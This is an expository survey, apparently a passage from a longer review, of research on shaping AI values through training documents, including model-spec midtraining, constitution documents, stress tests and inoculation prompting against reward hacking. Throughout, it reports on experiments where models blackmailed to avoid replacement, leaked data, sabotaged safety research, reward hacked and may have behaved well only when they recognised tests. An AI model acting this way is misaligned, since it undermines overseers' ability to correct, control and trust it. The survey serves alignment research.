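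Introducing these changes partway through pretraining sometimes works better than introducing them at the start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) began with safe text only and added the other interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the pretraining tokens. When the models generated text in the ordinary way, waiting until 20% or 60% often made them more robust, most clearly after fine-tuning on harmless data. Starting at 0% worked better when the researchers also steered the model towards safe text as it wrote.

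### Rewriting hate speech

With hate speech, the attitude is the main problem, so rewriting should have more to offer. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrote a collection of hateful statements in three steps:

1. A rewriting model with 3 billion parameters receives a statement and an instruction to restate it without the abuse.
2. A smaller model, trained on the original hate speech, runs alongside it. At each token, the program lowers the scores of the words that the smaller model favors most strongly compared with the rewriting model.
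3. The program generates several versions and keeps the one with the best average of two scores, one for being inoffensive and one for staying close to the original meaning.

The researchers then fine-tuned existing models on the rewritten collection. They tested each model by having it continue every prompt in a set 25 times. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which an automatic classifier judged at least one continuation toxic. For GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with about 1.5 billion parameters, toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18. It also fell from 0.40 to 0.19 on statements about people with disabilities, a category the researchers had left out of the rewritten collection. The paper's abstract reports a reduction from 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the score of the best competing methods, not the original model.

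An instruction alone achieved little, apparently because the rewriting model tended to keep much of the abuse. When Shao and colleagues used only this first step, the toxicity probability was 0.48, and adding the second step lowered it to 0.26. One concern is that the same classifier helped choose the rewrites and later graded the trained models. This overlap cannot explain most of the improvement, because the classifier had not helped choose the rewrites that produced the score of 0.26.

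The treatment made the models' writing more repetitive and less fluent. In GPT2-XL's output, the number of distinct three-word sequences relative to length fell by about half. Accuracy on MMLU fell by one point in GPT2-XL and by about two points in Llama 2 7B.

Shao and colleagues present their method as a way to clean pretraining data, but all the models they tested had already been pretrained on ordinary text. GPT2-XL had never trained on the hate speech collection, so deleting the collection would have left the model at 0.54. The experiment shows that rewritten hate speech can correct a pretrained model. It doesn't show whether a developer who found the same statements in a pretraining corpus should rewrite or delete them.

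### Documents about good and bad AI

Pretraining corpora also contain a lot of text about AI, from research on deceptive models to films about machines turning on their makers. A model answering as "an AI assistant" may draw on those descriptions. If most of them show AI behaving badly, the model could behave badly because it has learned to predict that an AI would. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

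Tice and colleagues designed their scenarios to test this idea. Besides the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI, they trained one on documents in which the AI took the misaligned action, one on the ordinary corpus, and one on a corpus with most text about AI removed. They filtered out that text using a list of terms such as "HAL 9000" and "OpenAI", which flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents.

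They also varied when the added documents appeared. Some models trained on them throughout pretraining and midtraining, some only in midtraining, and some in a short extra stage after midtraining. All the models then had the same post-training, with fine-tuning on about two million conversations and training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. "Matched" scenarios are those for which the researchers had generated documents.

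| Training text | Matched, before post-training | Unmatched, before | Matched, after | Unmatched, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Well-behaved AI, extra stage only | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |
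| Misaligned AI, throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Misaligned AI, extra stage only | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |

Adding good examples worked much better than deleting text about AI. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and explains why it rejects it. A model trained on the filtered corpus has hardly any examples of AI in such situations, good or bad.

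Each scenario has two options, so a model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose it 45% of the time and the model trained on bad examples throughout chose it 51% of the time. These rates may mostly reflect the lack of a clear preference. The ordinary model was also the most likely to favor an option because of its position in the list. Only the bad examples added late produced a strong preference for misconduct.

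Post-training narrowed the differences. Models trained on good examples only in midtraining then outperformed the ordinary model by about half as much as models trained on them throughout. This advantage was larger when the prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Tice and colleagues also tested two released models of similar size, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, which chose the misaligned action in 17% and 15% of the matched scenarios. These models had far more training and none of the added documents, yet they came close to the best result in the experiment. Better general training may therefore bring much of the same benefit, at least on this test.

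### How close the test was to the documents

The researchers generated about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents for each matched scenario, basing them on the test question, so training on them was a little like studying past exam papers. The unmatched scenarios were also fairly similar to the documents, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of scenarios from similar sources.

The right answers were also easy to recognize. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A small model could therefore score well just by learning that the AI in such texts picks the option that keeps humans in control. A good score may reflect a real disposition to choose that option or just knowledge of how AIs behave in these texts.

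Tice and colleagues found weaker results in several tests that were less closely related to the documents. Before post-training, good examples lowered the models' scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on a personality questionnaire, but post-training removed most of this effect. Good examples also did not protect against *emergent misalignment*, which is broad misconduct after training on a narrow kind of bad behavior. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all four main models gave extreme answers to unrelated questions. The model trained on good examples, for instance, recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

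Actual stories did worse than documents about the test situations. In one variation, the researchers added public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI character, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. Most of a novel is plot and scenery, so it contains less about the AI's conduct than an article of the same length. The novels were also less like the test, which the researchers think may be the main reason they did worse.

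Harmless fine-tuning did not undo the effect of the good examples. After another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, the models chose the misaligned action about as often as before. This is less impressive than the equivalent result in *Safety Pretraining*, because the ordinary model did not get worse here either.

Models trained with the added documents scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven general benchmarks, with larger drops on some of them. The model trained on good examples throughout scored 74% on easy science questions, compared with 85% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so they could not tell how much of the difference was due to chance.

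### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests these documents under conditions closer to those of a commercial model. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of bad ones. They omitted this stage for a third copy.

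All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not mask the effect of the documents. The three models ended up about equally capable.

On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the model trained on good documents chose the acceptable action most often and the one trained on bad documents least often, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and even smaller on the unmatched scenarios. All three models also did much better than the original ones, which left less room for a difference.

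The order did not hold in ordinary conversation. OpenAI used seven tests, which covered areas including compliance with its published rules, deception in real ChatGPT conversations, harmful advice and the removal of safety checks. On five of them, the models trained on the good and bad documents had similar scores. The model trained on the good documents behaved better than the other in a scenario that tempted it to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, but worse on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs involving human well-being. Both models did at least as well on every test as the one trained on neither set.

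The researchers also tested the models as agents, which act over several steps instead of only answering. Some tests gave the models chances to break rules secretly, and others gave them programming tasks they could complete only by cheating. The model trained on good documents did best on tests of collusion and falsified logs but worst on one that involved checking a long document. The three models' average scores across all the agent tests did not differ significantly.

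The dataset's creators replied that the results were more encouraging than OpenAI's summary suggested. The differences on the written scenarios had survived extensive reinforcement learning, and the model trained on good documents had done better on some of the agent tests that the documents addressed most directly. They also said they had made the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow experimental question, and that a better one could have a much larger effect on agents.

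The point about the dataset is fair, since OpenAI tested one set of documents. Its researchers also suggest trying others, such as texts that explain the rules a model should follow, and add that 340 million tokens may have been too few. The good agent results are harder to interpret, because selecting the favorable tests from a mixed set will usually turn up some successes. The creators also mentioned gains in conversation, but the bad documents produced most of these too. They acknowledged this and concluded that the documents mainly made alignment more prominent to the model, without giving it a particular character.

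### Why bad examples sometimes help

OpenAI's researchers similarly hypothesize that documents about AI misconduct, whatever the AI in them chooses, could give a model a clearer idea of misconduct, which might help it learn good conduct from later training. This would fit both the result in *Safety Pretraining* that models trained only on safe pages did worse and the rise in scores on nearly all of OpenAI's conversation tests during reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in mathematics, programming and reasoning, and it is unclear why it should teach a model to care about human well-being.

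Prominence alone also doesn't explain some of Tice and colleagues' results. Removing most text about AI should have made the subject less prominent, yet it reduced misaligned choices. Adding bad examples late in training made the models choose worse, both before and after post-training. However, spreading bad examples over all of training led to better choices after post-training than the ordinary corpus did. The amount of bad examples differed as well as the timing, with about 5.5 billion tokens when they were spread throughout and about 500 million when they were added late.

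Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier to remove in post-training. But some of the improvement came before post-training. In the model whose training data included bad examples throughout, the rate of misaligned choices fell sharply near the start of midtraining, although the share of bad documents had not changed. The researchers found no obvious fault in their set-up that would explain the drop.

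The documents might also teach a model to recognize tests. Both the good and the bad ones describe AI systems in situations like those that safety researchers invent, so a model trained on either might recognize such a situation and behave well for that reason. Its scores would then overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI did not control for this. Documents that describe the same dangers without reporting what any AI chose could help test the idea of prominence. If they improved behavior as much as the good and bad documents did, the AI's choice in the text would matter little. To rule out test recognition, researchers would also need to evaluate the model in situations it does not recognize as tests.

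Geodesic Research, which was behind much of Tice and colleagues' work, now writes that adding such documents is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through commercial post-training. It has moved from pretraining small models to midtraining one with 120 billion parameters, which it considers about as capable as o4-mini. It then trains the model with reinforcement learning on agent tasks to test whether its good behavior persists. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) deliberately uses documents in which AI systems misbehave, but only in a specially marked mode.

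## Documents that explain a model's rules before fine-tuning

OpenAI tested documents about invented AI systems. A developer can also write documents about the model it is training that explain which rules the model should follow and why, and train the model on them before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on examples of good conduct has a weakness, because an example usually fits several motives. The documents are meant to make up for this.

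Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on conversations in which it tells an accounting firm's client that last week's total was wrong. The model might learn to be honest, or it might learn to protect the firm from complaints. Both motives would produce the same replies except in cases such as an error that nobody could ever trace to the firm. More conversations of the same kind would not determine which motive the model learns, and no developer can write examples for every situation in which the two motives would lead to different replies.

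### Two values from the same examples

A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. OpenAI publishes one under that name, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had a rewriting model produce many synthetic documents that discuss a spec and the reasons behind it, much as in SDF. They trained a model on these documents to teach it the reasons for the behavior they wanted, then fine-tuned it on examples of that behavior.

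Li and colleagues illustrated the method with conversations in which the assistant stated cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone with those tastes might value affordable things, or American things, or might just like cream cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by attachment to America. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

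The two models generalized differently. The first preferred cheaper and more accessible options in art, transportation and fashion, none of which the fine-tuning had mentioned. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the same values more weakly, so the documents and conversations seemed to work together.

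### Agents that are about to be replaced

In a harder test, the model acted as a company's email agent. The emails showed that the company might replace it, and it could prevent this by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. For this test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should not assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single questions and answers, with no tools or emails.

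The table shows how often two models, both already trained as assistants, took a harmful action:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Training on the documents and then fine-tuning on answers without reasoning also worked better than fine-tuning with reasoning but without the documents. This could help developers who monitor a model by reading its reasoning, because training the reasoning directly may make it a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

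Li and colleagues then varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach the same rate of misconduct. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many when the examples had no written reasoning and a tenth as many when they did. These comparisons exclude the documents' tokens and come from one training run per condition. With the largest number of examples with written reasoning, Qwen3's misconduct fell almost to zero even without the documents. The documents may therefore have greatly reduced the number of examples Qwen3 needed without achieving anything that more examples could not.

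### Rules, reasons and subrules

Developers disagree about whether to give a model firm rules or to explain the values behind them. Explanations might help it handle cases that no rule covers, but they might also be too vague to constrain it. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules, using the same amounts of midtraining and fine-tuning data for each. The first spec contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third instead added more detailed subrules to match the second's length.

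Adding either subrules or reasons to the rules reduced harmful actions in the email test. It also reduced "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of policy misuse was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. In Qwen3, it was 6%, 2% and 0%. Reasons may have done better because subrules close only the loopholes that their writer thought of. However, results from a single set of five rules are limited evidence for how to write specs in general.

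### Documents about Claude's constitution

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that reasons also matter in fine-tuning examples. They wanted to stop Claude models from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in tests like the email scenario. When they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted a similar temptation, its average rate of such actions fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethical obligations.

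A much smaller dataset worked just as well. It contained 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. The AI in these conversations was never in danger and had nothing to gain, so the conversations resembled the test far less than the transcripts did. The quality of the advice mattered. The rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out the usual step of having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely.

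Kutasov and colleagues next trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In the best case, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither the documents nor the stories were about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories portrayed an AI with good "mental health", which could set boundaries or stay calm in a difficult conversation. The researchers are unsure whether that theme mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

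A model could also learn to recite its constitution without acting on it. To check for this, the researchers compared many experimental models and found that those that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. This is encouraging, but it does not show that recall improved conduct, because models trained on more documents tended to do better on both measures. The experimental models and the released Claude Opus 4.5 also gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

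Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them with constitution documents, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning. The three versions trained on documents kept their advantage over the fourth. However, this stage rewarded harmless behavior, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. In OpenAI's experiment, where the rewards had nothing to do with conduct, most of the documents' effect faded. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged it.

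### Knowing a value and acting on it

A team at Google DeepMind tried a similar approach on Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers listed the traits they wanted, then generated documents about a Gemini with those traits and conversations in which the assistant displayed them. They tested the trained model in situations unlike the training data. In one, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to endorse delusions. In another, an auditing model tried for five turns to make it act against one of the traits.

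Fine-tuning on the conversations improved results on all four safety tests. Midtraining on the documents improved results on most of them and often added to the effect of the conversations. The documents were much better than the conversations at teaching the model to name the traits when asked about important values. But the team's early midtrained models could list the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

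The team needed many weeks to get any benefit from midtraining, and early attempts badly damaged the model's general abilities. One difficulty was that a model can learn a pattern that isn't visible in any single training text. In one batch of conversations, the assistant sensibly asked for clarification whenever a question was vague. After training on them, the model asked for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?" The documents also repeated a plot in which a character criticizes Gemini and then realizes that Gemini was right, which the team thinks sent a confused signal. The traits document that worked best also explained how to weigh traits against each other and when not to apply them. These lessons are closer to practical advice than to findings, because the researchers did not test them separately.

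*Alignment midtraining for animals* describes a value that faded during later fine-tuning. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with concern for animals, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They asked both copies 26 open-ended questions about animal welfare and had another model grade the replies. The copy trained on documents scored 77%, and the other scored 40%. After fine-tuning on 2,500 unrelated examples, they scored 48% and 42%. After 5,000 examples, both scored 52%.

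The initial gap is weak evidence about whether documents are a better format, because the documents contained 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the answers only 0.19 million. The loss is more informative, because the later examples had nothing to do with animals and so did not train the model against compassion for them. The researchers suggest that the order of training may explain the loss. They added documents to a model that was already an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues, whose effects lasted better, started before post-training. The model trained on animal documents also showed more compassion towards people than a model trained on documents about urban density, and that difference did remain after further fine-tuning.

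### Choosing between a charter and a profit

None of these experiments shows what happens when a few fine-tuning examples favor a different motive from the documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, designed a task to find out. The model works as a dispatcher in an invented sea-trading world and assigns trading runs to crews. It could follow either of two motives:

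- The charter ignores price. A crew qualifies if it has the necessary skill and specialty and has completed fewer than three runs that week. Among the qualifying crews, the run goes to the one with the fewest runs that year, with three further rules for breaking ties.
- The profit motive simply favors the crew with the lowest total quote.

The researchers generated documents about AI dispatchers who follow the charter and others about dispatchers who maximize profit. They trained models on one set or the other, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, and trained control models only on ordinary text. After general fine-tuning to make the models assistants, they fine-tuned each on 8,192 dispatch examples. In the ambiguous examples, both motives led to the same choice of crew. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the motives led to different choices.

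The largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion parameters. The table shows how often it chose the charter's crew after 190 million tokens of midtraining documents:

| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% of examples favor profit | 2% of examples favor the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| None (control) | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| About profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

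In the first column, the same examples led to opposite choices depending on the documents, which confirms the main idea of Model Spec Midtraining. But replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favored profit reduced charter choices from 90% to 13%. A model with 27 billion parameters followed the same pattern, with the share falling from 75% to 5%, but a model with 4 billion parameters did not respond to the documents at all.

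Adding more charter documents hardly helped. When Baines and colleagues increased them to a billion tokens, GLM-4.5-Air still chose the charter's crew only 17% of the time after training with the 164 conflicting examples.

The result is less strange than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fit both motives and only these 164 distinguish them. The 164 also had a large effect on the control model, which chose the charter's crew 5% of the time when those examples favored profit and 77% when they favored the charter. The experiment compares a large amount of description with a small number of direct demonstrations, and the demonstrations mostly had the stronger effect.

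The conflicting examples did not override the documents equally in both directions, although Baines and colleagues write that they reversed the preference either way. In their results, the model trained on profit documents still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time and the charter's crew 38% of the time after examples that favored the charter. The control model chose the cheapest crew only 9% of the time after the same examples, so the profit documents still had considerable influence.

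Baines and colleagues also give three sizes for the conflicting data: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. They describe the examples as 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so 164 of them should total between 49,000 and 197,000 tokens, which rules out the smallest figure. Most of those tokens describe the runs and crews. The model trains to predict only the answer, which is about 2% of each example, or perhaps 1,000 to 4,000 tokens in total. The 190 million tokens of documents are 47.5 million tokens shown four times. By any of these counts, the documents contain more than 200 times as many tokens as the conflicting examples.

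The charter-trained model that had only ambiguous examples and the one that had the 164 conflicting ones were almost indistinguishable in conversation. Both answered questions about the charter's rules about equally well, and both recited the rules when asked how they would choose a crew. They were also about equally likely to favor following a rule over making more money in unrelated situations. A developer who only interviewed the two models would have missed that one of them usually didn't follow the charter when assigning crews.

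### Rules that no example demonstrates

Developers also hope that documents will teach rules for situations that their fine-tuning examples leave out. Baines and colleagues tested this with documents that covered seven charter rules. The fine-tuning examples always followed the charter, but two of the rules, the limit of three runs a week and one of the tie-breakers, never decided the outcome.

Models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly with or without the documents. In cases that depended on the two rules that were not demonstrated, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. This is real generalization, but a developer could not rely on a model that follows an important rule half the time.

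Even these gains depended partly on examples. About half of the charter documents worked through a specific case, much as a fine-tuning example would. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two rules with general descriptions, the gains shrank. In a separate test with ambiguous fine-tuning, a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters chose the charter's crew 22% of the time without charter documents, 65% with the usual ones and 37% with documents that contained no worked cases. Description alone therefore had some effect, but worked cases accounted for much of the gain.

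A second experiment used "Python 4", an invented version of the programming language. The documents described eight unusual rules, such as writing AND and OR in capitals, and the fine-tuning examples used only four of them. Before fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air applied the other four rules in 75% of the tests designed for them, compared with less than 1% for a control model. The rate fell to 68% after 256 examples and to 50% after 1,024. In a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, it fell from 48% to 9%. As in the animal study, fine-tuning weakened what the model had learned even though the examples did not contradict it.

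### Rewards instead of examples

Reinforcement learning also weakened the charter's influence. This test required a model that could reason reliably, so Baines and colleagues measured how midtraining had changed the parameters of a pretrained 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, then added the same changes to the finished assistant version.

When this model was fine-tuned on ambiguous examples, the charter documents influenced it less than they had influenced GLM-4.5-Air. They raised the share of charter choices by 20 percentage points over the control in the paper's full results, though its main text gives 34. The difference was only 8 points when the researchers instead rewarded the model for correct answers on ambiguous cases and had it answer without reasoning first. Every version trained this way preferred the cheapest crew, perhaps because comparing prices is an easier way to earn the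 reward than working through the charter.

Letting the model reason before answering did not restore the charter's influence. The charter documents gave it a moderate advantage over the control at first, but that advantage shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. In its written reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have learned from the documents, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was disregarding them.

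### Why the results differ

The ship-dispatch task differs from the more successful experiments in ways that probably make documents less effective. The charter is an arbitrary procedure, and the researchers told their rewriting models that a dispatcher's defining objective is to apply it exactly. Some documents mention fairness or the need for clear records, but they justify the rules much less than a constitution does. Li and colleagues found that bare rules generalized worse than rules with reasons. The dispatch examples gave no reasons, and a typical answer was one line naming a run and a crew. Kutasov and colleagues found that thoughtful explanations made their examples far more effective. Models may also adopt values that ordinary text already praises, such as honesty, more easily than a tie-breaking rule for ships.

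Baines and colleagues chose an invented world so that such associations would not affect the results. Their findings do not depend entirely on that world, because they also repeated parts of Li and colleagues' work. In the email scenario, their tests of the released models closely matched the original results. They then replaced some of the good fine-tuning examples with answers that violated the spec. With 2% bad examples, misconduct in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31% if the model had trained on the documents, and from 44% to 65% if it had not. Misconduct stayed much lower with the documents, but the increase was at least as large, so the documents did not make the model less sensitive to bad examples. At 20% bad examples, the model with documents misbehaved as often as one with no added training. Qwen3 reached that point only at 80%.

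Li and colleagues had reported that bad examples increased misbehavior much less. But in that experiment, their Qwen2.5 model misbehaved about 50% of the time even with no bad examples, compared with 5% in their main results, so the rate had little room to rise.

Baines and colleagues also repeated the cheese experiment on six models, approximating the parts of the data and scoring that were not public. They asked whether the documents changed what a model learned from the cheese conversations, or only taught the value directly. For this they calculated

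interaction = (documents and cheese) − (cheese only) − (documents only) + (neither)

where each term is how strongly a model shows the value after that training. A positive result means that the combination did more than the two parts added together. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five could not be distinguished from zero. The Llama model showed the effect for American values but not for affordability. So documents can change how a model interprets ambiguous examples, but the effect is less regular than the original demonstration suggests.

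The critics accept that documents can steer a model when the examples are ambiguous, and that they add to the benefit of fine-tuning that already demonstrates the right behavior. They trained most versions only once, and they expect AI companies to have better methods than the published ones they copied. They object to relying on documents to correct flaws in later training, which Kutasov and colleagues do not recommend either. The two groups disagree more about how often such flaws matter in practice. Anthropic has used its methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5 and reports better behavior, but those models also had improved fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much the documents contributed. A more direct test would be to add 164 conflicting examples to the fine-tuning of a model trained on constitution documents, then observe how it behaves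 as an agent as well as how it answers in conversation.

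## Documents that present reward hacking as acceptable

Reinforcement learning can accidentally teach a model behavior that contradicts its developer's documents. If an automatic grader gives full marks to work that only looks finished, the model learns to reward hack, even if its constitution calls for honesty. Some researchers therefore assume that a model will sometimes learn to cheat, and try to limit what else it learns from cheating.

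### From cheating to wider misconduct

Researchers first saw emergent misalignment in models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that these models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Reward hacking can have the same effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) describe the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks they could pass by cheating. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

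*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) found that a model can learn to misbehave on one kind of task without changing its other behavior if researchers add a suitable penalty to the training. But general misbehavior fitted the training examples better and held up better under small changes to the model. According to a survey that the paper cites, experts had not expected misbehavior to spread from one kind of task to others.

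### The same behavior with another meaning

Inoculation prompting changes the context of a behavior in the training examples without changing the behavior itself. Suppose an assistant fills a tide table with invented numbers because nobody will check them. A model trained on this example may learn to deceive people. If the harbor board had first asked for a fake table to test its inspectors, the assistant would be helping with an audit by inventing the same numbers.

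Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated the method with two harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it picked up both habits. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, and tested the resulting model without the instruction. It answered in English but still often used capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" similarly prevented nearly all the wider misconduct caused by training on insecure code.

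Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method in parallel, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They found that the instructions that most strongly elicit an unwanted behavior before training are also the best at preventing it afterwards. MacDiarmid and colleagues then used the method in reinforcement learning. When they told their models in the prompt that reward hacking was acceptable, the models still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned.

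The misconduct can return when a prompt resembles the training context. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers even under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", whereas the original model did not.

To approximate reinforcement learning more closely, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had written itself under an inoculation prompt. With that prompt present, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. With a similar prompt or one that meant the opposite, it gave no misaligned answers.

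### Moving the explanation into documents

Using an inoculation prompt requires control over the training run, and the prompt can make a model start cheating sooner. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could inoculate a model in advance, protecting it even in training that its developer did not control.

Tan and colleagues trained a small model to write in capitals when its instructions said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when they said "You are Bob". They then trained it on capitalized Spanish with one of these prompts. "You are Bob" kept the Spanish from spreading about as well as an explicit instruction did, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on the capitals. Earlier training can therefore give a prompt the meaning it needs to work as an inoculation, though not consistently.

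Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 synthetic documents (about 200 million tokens) that describe reward hacking as helping developers find and fix weaknesses in their training tasks. They trained the assistant model Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary ones, then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems that rewarded cheating. They also ran the same reinforcement learning on the original model, with an inoculation prompt in some runs and without one in others.

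The documents changed the model's stated views. In tests of belief depth, it described reward hacking favorably even when challenged, and it judged its own cheating more favorably than the original model did. On average, it was more approving than the original model was when given one of the two inoculation prompts.

Jose and Stastny measured misalignment by averaging ten scores between 0 and 1. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor. The other two measured how often the model tried blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague for misconduct. After learning to cheat, the model trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, and the original model scored 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs. With an inoculation prompt, the original model scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

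Some of the difference was there before reinforcement learning. The documents alone had raised the blackmail score from about 0 to about 0.9, for reasons that Jose and Stastny could not fully explain. Without the blackmail test, the average scores were:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

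Learning to cheat therefore raised the score about four times as much in the model trained on the documents as in the original model. The original model's score barely rose, so an inoculation prompt had little to prevent in that model. These nine measures are stronger evidence of harm from the documents than of benefit from inoculation prompting.

The model trained on the documents learned to cheat sooner, but extra practice at cheating probably does not explain its higher misalignment score. Both models cheated almost every time by the end. Once every attempt at a problem earns the same reward, this type of reinforcement learning teaches the model almost nothing more, and misalignment stayed flat from that point on. Inoculation prompts still worked on the model trained on the documents, although one of the two prompts was unreliable.

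Jose and Stastny cite an outside replication of the Anthropic experiment that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested. A replication can detect a benefit only if cheating first causes substantial misconduct, and it may not, since misconduct rose only slightly in the original Llama model. Jose and Stastny's own result also seems to conflict with *Alignment midtraining for animals*, which reports that documents with a similar purpose did work on Anthropic's model. The two experiments used different models, documents and training tasks, any of which could explain the difference.

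### Adding an association or overriding one

Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 more documents, totaling 59 million tokens, to test whether documents could influence what a model learns from this reinforcement learning at all. These described reward-hacking AIs as consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. A model that trained on the documents and then learned to cheat gave consequentialist reasons much more often when it answered ethical questions. Neither step alone made the model noticeably more consequentialist.

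Jose and Stastny conclude that it is easier for documents to add a new association than to override an old one. Pretraining has presumably already linked cheating to other kinds of misconduct, using far more text than Jose and Stastny could generate. This fits the finding in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that general misconduct influences how a model handles pretraining text more than narrow misconduct does. They also suspect that their documents strengthened the old association, which would explain why the model ended up worse than the original rather than no better.

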